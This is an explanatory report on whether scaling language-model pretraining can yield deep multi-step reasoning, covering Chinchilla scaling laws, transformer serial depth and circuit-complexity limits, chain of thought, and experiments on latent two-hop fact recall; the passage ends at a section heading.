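# Can Scaling Pretraining Alone Produce Deep Reasoning? Network Depth, Training Objective and the Supply of Text

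## What is pretraining, and what would deep reasoning require of it?

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a neural network learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. For years, models improved as developers scaled up pretraining with larger networks, more text and more computing power. People disagree about whether further scaling can also produce the long chains of careful reasoning that an AI would need to transform society. Doubters point to the limited number of steps the network carries out in a row before it produces its next word. They add that predicting text may reward long reasoning only weakly, and that good text is finite.

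### Predicting the next token

Before the model receives the sentence "The cat sat on the mat.", a separate program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words: "The", "cat", "sat", "on", "the", "mat" and the full stop. A rarer word would be split into several tokens. The model's only task is to use the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 25%, "floor" 15% and "of" almost 0%.

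The score for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 25% on "mat" gives a score of 1.39, while 90% would have given 0.11 and 1% would have given 4.61. The average score over a large amount of text is the *cross-entropy loss*, or prediction error, measured in nats. A model with a loss of 1.39 is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers can train on so much text because it already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

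Nearly all of these models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the input, mixes in information from the other tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. The computer processes all the tokens within a layer in parallel, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. One run through the whole stack is a *forward pass*. It predicts one next token when the model is generating text, but in training, where the whole text is already available, it predicts the next token at every position at once. A *backward pass* then calculates how a small change in each *parameter* (an adjustable number in the network) would change the loss, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

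A *base model* has been pretrained but not trained any further. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. *Post-training* is all the training that comes afterward. It includes training on chosen answers, which the model learns to imitate, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

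### How prediction error falls with scale

The case for scaling began with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes. They found that the loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as the size of the network, the amount of text or the amount of computing grows. When only the network's size limits performance, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. They also found that the network's shape hardly matters. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

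Their advice on spending was to put most of any extra computing into a bigger network. With ten times the budget, the network should grow about 5.5 times and the text only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and concluded that network and text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from a technical choice: Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the nudges shrink as training goes on) for all run lengths, which made training on less text look worse than it had to. Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula that everyone now calls the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

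$L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The first term, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. The second shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, both at a slowing rate.

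For each token, a forward pass needs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass needs about four more. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For a fixed C, a larger network must train on less text, and the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter.

For example, Hoffmann and colleagues pair a network of 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10⁹ × 20.2 × 10⁹, or about 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The size penalty is 0.35 and the text penalty is 0.53, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.53, or about 2.58 when the terms are added before rounding. At that loss, the network typically assigns a probability of some 7 or 8% to the correct token.

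The full-scale test compared Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Both took about the same amount of compute to train. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The fit itself did not survive unchanged. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which members of the Chinchilla team confirmed, and the paper had printed its constants with too much rounding. Taken at face value the old fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which clashed with the 20 that its own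 team had used; the new fit gives about 20. For the small case above, the revised formula predicts a loss of 2.53. (So does the old one with its unrounded constants. At this size nearly all of the gap is rounding.)

The revised formula also predicts how much the loss rises when network size and text are out of balance. For the same 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the balanced split gives a predicted loss of 2.53. A network four times as large with a quarter of the text gives 2.63, and one a quarter of the size with four times the text gives 2.61. Increasing both network size and text tenfold from the balanced split takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 2.13, which removes a little over half of the error that scale can remove.

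The rule of 20 has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count one uses. The constants are less stable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to small models on newer data and got an E of 1.35, so the "floor" depends on the text, how it is split into tokens and the fitting procedure. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that such choices can lead to significantly different conclusions. The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's and reports smaller errors on most of its tests.

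The formula leaves out details that matter more for the question of reasoning. N is the total number of parameters, whether they are in six layers or sixty. L is an average over all kinds of text, so we can't tell from the loss alone which problems a model can solve.

### What makes reasoning deep

*Deep reasoning* here means reasoning in which many steps each depend on the result of the last. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled in independently, even all at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard puzzle, but a thousand helpers would speed up only the stack. Liu and colleagues call the easy kind of problem wide and the hard kind deep. They complain that scaling research usually reports computing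 as one number, which lumps the two together. The formula C = 6ND is an example.

Recall is also different from deep reasoning. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. One of the questions the sceptic picks at random from MMLU is who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. Answering it takes one stored fact, or at most two joined together. A model could store millions of such facts, and answer thousands of such questions in parallel, without ever carrying out forty dependent steps.

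Depth, though, is a property of the problem, not of a particular way of solving it. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 sequential steps, but the numbers also form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, so a single multiplication gives the total. Liu and colleagues concede that a type of problem may be deep in general while most cases found in practice have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer computed in parallel may be good enough.

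### Why transformative AI comes into it

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Patel describes it more practically as systems that can automate most cognitive labour, including the work of making better AI. Much of that labour appears to be deep in the sense above. A researcher designs an experiment, and the result decides what the next experiment should be. A programmer cannot fix the second fault until the first is fixed and the program runs far enough to reach it. Patel's sceptic uses a month-long job as the test, and says that next-token prediction offers very few useful examples of such work.

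Liu and colleagues likewise expect parallel computing to fall short on tasks such as planning and scientific discovery. They have proofs for certain formal decision problems, but the claim is a hypothesis for research as people practise it.

In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Fabien Roger compares the number of consecutive steps in human thought with the number of layers in a language model. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a person who thinks for a few minutes goes through more than 100,000 steps in a row. Roger doubts that even 2,000 would be enough for a complicated plan, and Chinchilla has 80 layers. This is an analogy with the brain, and nobody has measured how many steps a computer would need. A trained network might well do more with each step than a neuron does, but even a very generous correction for that leaves a large gap.

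### Three meanings of "pretraining alone"

People who argue about whether pretraining alone can reach deep reasoning often have different machines in mind.

On the strictest reading, the base model *answers at once*, so the first token after the question must be the answer or the start of it. All the reasoning must happen inside the network, within a single forward pass or a very few.

On a looser reading, the same base model, with the same training, may write out its steps before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, so a result worked out in the top layer re-enters at the bottom and passes through all the layers again. Roger counts the gain as the number of layers times the number of tokens written, then discounts it heavily because most tokens in ordinary prose carry no useful intermediate result. If only one in ten does, 4,000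 written tokens still multiply the available steps by 400, from 80 to 32,000 in a model with 80 layers. A longer question would not help in the same way, because the network processes the tokens it reads in parallel.

On the loosest reading, *post-training follows*, and "alone" means that only pretraining grows. Developers enlarge pretraining, keep post-training roughly the same, and hope that the larger base model will produce deep reasoning. This reading is closest to how companies build the products people use.

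### The sceptical argument

Set out in full, the argument against relying on pretraining has three premises.

1. **Limited depth.** A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, whatever the question. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, puts it in terms of two requests: "what's 2+2" and a 30×30 maze get exactly the same number of layers. Scaling need not add many. Gopher has four times Chinchilla's parameters, and it too has 80 layers, each of them wider. The next section takes up what theorists have proved about such fixed stacks.
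2. **Weak incentive.** Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and few tokens hang on a long chain of reasoning. Suppose, to pick a number, that one token in a thousand does. A model that learned to raise its probability on those tokens from 10% to 90% would lower its average loss by about 0.002. In the small case above, merely doubling the parameters lowers it by about 0.08. A network could therefore go on improving for a long time by way of vocabulary, style and facts.
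3. **Finite text.** The Chinchilla law calls for text in proportion to the network. By the estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues, a network of 1 trillion parameters should have 21.2 trillion tokens, and one of 10 trillion parameters 216 trillion. The law also assumes that fresh text is always to be had, an assumption that Qin and colleagues describe as increasingly inaccurate, because computing grows faster than the supply of good text.

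The conclusion is that more pretraining alone will not produce the deep reasoning that transformative AI would need.

How much of this applies depends on which of the three machines one has in mind.

| | Limited depth | Weak incentive | Finite text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model answers at once | Direct threat | Threat | Threat |
| The base model may write out its steps | Threat only to each single step | Threat | Threat |
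| Post-training follows | Threat only to each single step | Indirect threat | Threat to further growth of the base |

Limited depth is the only premise that could show by itself that a model cannot reason through a particular problem. If a problem needs 10,000 dependent steps and the network can perform only a few hundred in one pass, a model that answers immediately cannot work it out, however good its training. It would need a shortcut or a remembered answer. If the model can write out its intermediate steps, limited depth only requires that each step be small enough for one pass.

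Deep reasoning then depends more on the incentive that pretraining provides. A base model writes the kind of text it was trained to predict, and people seldom write down every step of their thinking. Being able to write out its reasoning does little for a model that never learned which steps to write. Post-training partly addresses this, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer directly, but it can only reward answers the model sometimes produces. Patel's believer thinks one success in a hundred attempts is enough to start from, while the sceptic replies that such training brings out abilities that were already there. If the sceptic is right, a weak incentive in pretraining still limits the model after post-training.

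The finite supply of text limits how far all three machines can grow, but it does not rule out any particular feat of reasoning. At some point developers can no longer increase both the size of the network and the amount of new text it trains on. Whether that point comes too early for deep reasoning depends on how much text there is and how much more of it deep reasoning would require.

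## How many steps in a row can one forward pass compute?

A forward pass is a chain of functions, one per layer, each applied to the previous one's output (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). To compute a token's new list of numbers, a layer can use the lists of that token and all earlier tokens. Developers block it from using later tokens, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

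Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. Suppose an 80-layer model is partway through a detective story and layer 50, at the word "umbrella", combines two clues into the conclusion that the butler lied. Only layers 51 to 80 can use that conclusion, at "umbrella" or at any later word. That leaves 30 layers to work out whatever follows from the lie, however long the story continues. Information can return to the lower layers only through the output, because each token the model writes is fed back in at layer 1.

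A network's *serial depth* is the longest run of dependent steps in one forward pass, which equals the number of layers times the handful of steps inside each. The number of parameters affects it only indirectly. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the parameters and lets each layer process more numbers in parallel, but adds no layers.

### A shuffle worked out by hand

Five balls lie in positions 1 to 5, and a list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction is a *permutation*, which means it sends every ball to a position and no two balls to the same one. Here are four instructions, followed by the results of combining them.

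| Instruction | Ball in 1 goes to | Ball in 2 goes to | Ball in 3 goes to | Ball in 4 goes to | Ball in 5 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A, then B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C, then D | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The obvious way to find where the ball that starts in position 2 ends up is to follow it through each instruction. A sends it to 3, B sends it from 3 to 4, C leaves it at 4, and D sends it to 3. Each look-up needs the result of the one before, so a list of 1,024 instructions takes 1,024 look-ups in a row. An 80-layer model that used this method, with one look-up per layer, could complete only 80 of them, less than a tenth of the list.

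Helpers can do this faster. One person merges A and B into a single instruction while another merges C and D, which gives the fifth and sixth rows. A second round merges those two into the last row, where the ball from position 2 again ends up in 3. The helpers do more work in total because they must track all five balls, but each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take only 10 rounds.

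Ten is a lot less than 1,024, but it still grows with the list: 2,048 instructions take 11 rounds, and a million take 20. A transformer's stack doesn't grow. So is there some cleverer method, with a number of rounds that stays the same however long the list gets? Nobody has found one for five balls, and most theorists believe that none exists. (For four balls or fewer there is one.)

### The class TC0

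Theorists make such questions precise with *circuits*, networks of simple gates whose wires run only from the inputs towards the output. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Each input length n has its own circuit, but the depth must be the same for all of them, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All but NOT can take any number of inputs. MAJORITY gates let circuits count and add up long columns of numbers within these limits on depth and number of gates.

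A transformer layer mostly multiplies numbers of limited precision and sums the products over many tokens, which a circuit of small constant depth can also do. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives a deeper circuit whose depth is still constant. Proofs along these lines place every fixed-depth transformer that answers in a single forward pass inside TC0, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), who had proved part of this result earlier, take it as their starting point in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The result holds for any parameter values, so training cannot remove the limit.

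To use this to prove that transformers can't solve a problem, one has to show that the problem is outside TC0. Composing permutations of five objects belongs to a class called *NC1*, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that can grow like the logarithm of n, as in the method with helpers. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in that class. Most complexity theorists think TC0 is smaller than NC1, which would put the permutation problem outside TC0, but nobody has proved this.

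Other impossibility claims rest on similar assumptions, with larger classes in place of NC1. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows like the logarithm of the input length n. NL contains those it could solve with the same amount of memory if it could also make guesses that were always right. P contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n.

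| Problem | A fixed-depth transformer that answers at once fails on long inputs, unless |
|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | TC0 = NC1 |
| Telling whether two points in a network are connected | TC0 contains L |
| The same with one-way connections | TC0 = NL |
| Deciding what follows from a set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses) | TC0 = P |

Each class in the series TC0, NC1, L, NL, P contains the one before it. The assumption in the last row is the safest, because TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P.

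For one model of a transformer, the limit on the shuffle can be proved without any unproven assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, whereas the usual proofs let the number of bits grow slowly with the input. Such transformers can compute only functions in AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates, and composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC0. Real models compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers however long the input is, so this model may describe them better.

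### Why width and filler tokens don't help

Widening the layers doesn't remove the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

*Filler tokens*, meaningless symbols such as a row of dots added after the question, also don't increase the number of steps a model can compute in a row. Each dot adds another column of calculations, and a big job can be divided among the columns. But because the dots are all there from the start, they don't carry any result from the top of the network back to the bottom, and they pass through the same 80 layers at the same time as everything else.

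Merrill and Sabharwal also compared width and depth experimentally. They trained small transformers on 100 million lists of permutations, drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce (A to D above are among them). After each permutation, the model had to give the combined effect of all the permutations so far. They recorded the longest list on which each network was right at least 95% of the time, using the best of several training runs.

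At a width of 512, in models with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers needed for a list of n permutations was about 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the length of the list required about five more layers. At a depth of 6 layers, with widths from 128 to 1,024, the longest list a model could handle was about 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7 permutations, where w is the width, so doubling the width added about seven permutations. By these fits, a list of 100 permutations needs about 16 layers at a width of 512, while a six-layer network would need a width of around 840,000. That width is far beyond the range tested, but the fits clearly favor adding layers over adding width for long lists.

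### What a little more depth adds

A transformer whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length can compute the shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough to run any *finite-state machine* over n tokens. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The shuffle is an example, and its states are the 120 possible arrangements of the balls. The construction in the proof merges neighbours in pairs, as the helpers did, and uses 45 layers for 1,024 instructions.

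By the same formula, a 32-layer network is guaranteed to handle inputs of up to about 55 tokens, and an 80-layer network up to about 220,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) The TC0 result therefore matters much less for problems of this kind. An 80-layer network still fails on long enough inputs, but those inputs may have to be longer than a novel.

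A similar proof shows that about 18 + 2 × log₂ n layers are enough to determine whether one point can be reached from another in a network of n points with one-way connections. The first round finds which points are within two steps of each other, and each later round doubles that distance. With 32 layers this covers 128 points, and with 80 layers 2.1 billion. The second figure is impractical because the method also needs n³ filler tokens as a workspace, which is about two million for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. The method also uses a kind of attention that can draw on later tokens, which ordinary language models lack. The filler helps here only because there are extra layers to process it.

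Even a transformer of logarithmic depth can't evaluate an arbitrary circuit or work out what follows from a set of Horn clauses, unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

### What written steps add

A model that is allowed to write tokens before it answers can work through the shuffle one instruction at a time, writing down the balls' positions after each one. To write the next line, it has to find the previous line and the next instruction, then apply the instruction to those positions, which takes only a few layers. A list of 1,024 instructions takes 1,024 lines, but the last line needs no more layers than the first.

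How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the amounts.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What the model can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| About log₂ n | 10 | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | Every finite-state machine, including the shuffle |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | One-way connections in a network, among others |
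| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems in P |

For the first row, the 2023 paper showed only that a logarithmic number of steps keeps the model inside L. A later argument, set out in the 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, lowered the limit to TC0. It relies on the number of possible sequences being small. If each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 sequences. A wide, shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and output its answer. A thousand steps allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, which is too many to check this way.

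When the number of extra layers or written tokens grows only logarithmically with input length, layers add more computing power than tokens. Ten extra rounds inside the network can compose a thousand permutations, while ten written bits don't let the model compute anything that a wide network couldn't compute without them.

For longer chains, Li and colleagues show that a transformer that writes T steps can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can compute. It writes the value of one gate per token, looking up that gate's inputs among the tokens already written. This works for a circuit of any shape. Even if a thousand gates form a single line, which is the worst case for a forward pass, the model needs only a thousand tokens.

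These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, and the proofs use somewhat idealised networks, with attention that can pick out exactly one earlier token. Li and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained on large amounts of synthetic data. On composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating circuits, the networks that answered immediately either needed a great many layers or failed. With written steps, they succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers. But the last rows of the table require a lot of writing, such as a million tokens for a question of a thousand, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that it would be practical to run a large model for as long as the theory allows.

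On some problems, a developer can't save time by having the model write many short chains at once and take a vote. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) consider a network of points that forms two separate paths, given to the model as a jumbled list of links. The model has to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the starting point. In their simplified account of written reasoning, each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If each path has 100 links, 99 steps are enough to find the answer, but with 49 or fewer the model has exactly a 50% chance of being right. A majority vote among chains that short also has a 50% chance of being right.

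They also prove a version of this result for transformers. Assuming that TC0 does not contain L, a vote among any polynomial number of constant-length chains does hardly better than chance, while one chain of polynomial length solves the problem. When they tested existing reasoning models on the two-path task, voting had little effect below a minimum chain length.

### Counting the steps in real models

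"Constant depth" in these theorems could mean a depth of 8 or 8 billion. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a figure for four of Google's open Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. To measure how much reasoning a model can do that people reading its written steps can't see, they count the steps in the longest path of calculation that doesn't pass through a written token.

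This count allows each gate to combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or to apply a function to one number. Each gate in a sequence adds 1 to the depth, and gates that work in parallel add 1 in total. Summing 1,152 numbers takes 11 levels of addition. The first level adds the numbers in pairs, the next adds those sums in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Multiplying each of 1,152 inputs by its own parameter and summing the results therefore has a depth of 12, 1 for the multiplications and 11 for the sum.

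The smallest of the four has 1 billion parameters and 26 layers, each 1,152 numbers wide. In 22 of the layers, a token can attend only to the 512 most recent tokens. Each of these layers has a depth of 169: 71 for the attention step, 28 for the feed-forward step, 17 for each of four rescaling steps, and 2 for two additions. In the other four layers, a token can attend to the full input of up to 32,768 tokens, and the longer sums raise each layer's depth to 181. With 48 more for the steps before the first layer and after the last, the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

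| Model | Layers | Width | Serial depth, at most | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 27 and the depth by a factor of about 2.6. Nearly all of the increase in depth comes from the extra layers. The largest model is more than four times as wide as the smallest, but the extra width adds only two levels to most of the sums.

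These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit may compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally not feasible. The definition limits the circuit's size to rule out a gigantic table of answers to every possible input, which would be shallow but uninformative. The figures also depend on what counts as one step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and looked for more ways to compute in parallel. They got 1,954 for the same 1-billion-parameter model. The 4,490 figure shouldn't be compared with the number of steps in a human train of thought, because most of the model's steps are single additions inside long sums. The ratios between models are more trustworthy than the totals, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs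 report depth as a multiple of some public model's.

Their rule of thumb puts the depth of a standard transformer at about L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the input length in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. For a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 86 to the depth. Doubling the width raises that to 90, an increase of less than 5% for about four times as many parameters, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

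### Depth has grown slowly

Developers could give models many more layers, but they generally have not. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open models, depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so models with ten times the active parameters are about 1.8 times as deep. Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are a minority of the total. The four Gemma 3 models fit this trend fairly well, with an exponent of about 0.29.

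Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and active parameters grow as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla law recommends. By their count, no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 steps in a row. Two recent models are above the trend. Kimi K3's extra depth comes from a different kind of attention. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rebalances sets of 16 numbers in each of its 61 layers. The routine has no learned parameters and could hardly be doing any reasoning, so they treat that case as a flaw in their measure.

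The leading companies don't publish the designs of their best models. Sheffield and colleagues quote the one public statement about depth. After people raised concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and GPT-4's depth is secret. But the claim is consistent with the trend in open models, whose depth has grown by 22% a year. At that rate, depth would double in the three and a half years between the releases of GPT-4, in March 2023, and Astra.

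The statement is also consistent with a recent jump in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even that increase would be small compared with the growth in parameters, data and compute over the history of these models.

### Do the theorems matter for inputs of ordinary length?

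A critic can accept every theorem above and still doubt that they apply much to real models. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and require the right answer every time, whereas a real model has a maximum input length and may be useful if it is usually right. For any fixed length, some circuit computes the right answer, and a trained network might well have learned a shallow one.

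Shallow methods are sometimes easy to find. Suppose someone flips a light switch 1,000 times and asks whether the light is on. One could follow every flip, or just count the flips and check whether the total is even. Li and colleagues note that a single layer is enough for this in practice. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues, extends the idea to any finite-state machine, showing how a shallow transformer can replace the machine's step-by-step run. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the paper's logarithmic-depth construction needs different parameters for every input length and leaves out some standard parts of a transformer. Their 2025 proof removed both restrictions. Their experiments also suggest that training can find such a method, since the trained networks needed 4.8 layers for each doubling of the list, compared with 4 in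 the theoretical construction.

So the critic is right about problems like the shuffle. An 80-layer network has more than enough layers for any list of permutations it is likely to be given, and the TC0 result alone gives no reason to expect failure. But ordinary pretraining may not teach it the method. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks were trained on 100 million examples of one exercise, and the web contains nothing similar.

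The critic's argument is weaker when the reasoning has more to keep track of. Merging instructions in pairs works for five balls because a merged instruction is a short table, with five entries that give the destination from each starting position. If a computer program uses 30 bits of memory, that memory can be in about a billion states, so a table giving the effect of two program steps from every state would have about a billion entries. With a few hundred bits, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some programs have a special structure that allows a shortcut, but there is no known general method, and there can't be one if P differs from NC.

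Much of the reasoning people hope to get from AI seems closer to the program than to the five balls. Examples include drawing conclusions from rules, where each conclusion may trigger further rules, and planning under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely held assumptions, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve the general planning problem. Many practical cases may be easier. But where no shortcut exists, the number of layers sets a hard limit on how many steps in a row the model can compute before it has to write something down.

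## How well do models reason without writing out their steps?

In theory, an 80-layer network can perform many steps in sequence, but a trained model may use far fewer. To find out, researchers make models answer immediately, either by allowing only a few tokens of output or by starting the reply with "Answer:". The scores measure what a trained network can do in roughly one forward pass. Pretraining may account for only part of that performance, because nearly all the models tested have had some post-training.

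### Two facts in one question

The simplest test is the *two-hop question*, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The model has to look up the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Texas is the *bridge entity*, which joins the two facts and appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Models often fail questions that require only two dependent steps, even when they know both facts. Press and colleagues named this the *compositionality gap* in 2023, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as persistent. A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that a model took both steps, either. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model could answer Austin without first identifying Texas, because many web pages mention the two cities together.

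Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), tested each look-up separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the first look-up finds the bridge, Stevie Wonder, and the second finds his mother. They tested whether the network recalled Wonder more strongly when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described someone else. Then they tested whether stronger recall of Wonder made the model better use what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found the two-step pathway in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first look-up but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first look-up but not at the second.

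### Why the first answer has to come early

Within a single pass, results move only upward through the layers, so it matters where the network stores its facts. Take the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the network works out "John Lennon" at layer 20 but stores his wife's name only in layer 10, it can't combine the two facts in that pass, because the computation is already past layer 10. Writing "John Lennon" first would solve the problem.

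In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this in six open models. They started with 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and discarded those that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For instance, if a model completed "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", it was probably just naming a famous spouse.

To see when an answer forms, they copied a token's list of numbers from one layer into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what those numbers stand for. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, that layer already held the bridge. This worked in only some cases, and for those cases the table gives the average of the first layer where it worked.

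| Model | Layers | Bridge appears, when the model answers correctly | Bridge appears, when it answers wrongly | Final answer appears, when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

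In every model the bridge appears before the final answer, as expected if the network looks up the bridge first and then the answer. It is less clear that the models fail because the bridge forms too late. When the answer is wrong, the bridge forms later than in correct cases for four of the models, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

An intervention by Biran and colleagues gives better evidence for lateness. They took the numbers from a later layer, put them back at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue, so that the middle layers processed the half-finished result a second time. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. However, they used the correct answer to choose the best pair of layers for each question, and a 32-layer network offers hundreds of pairs, so some of those successes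 may be luck. The experiment does show that the network often contained the missing fact, but in layers before the one where the model had to use it.

### Facts that the model never saw together

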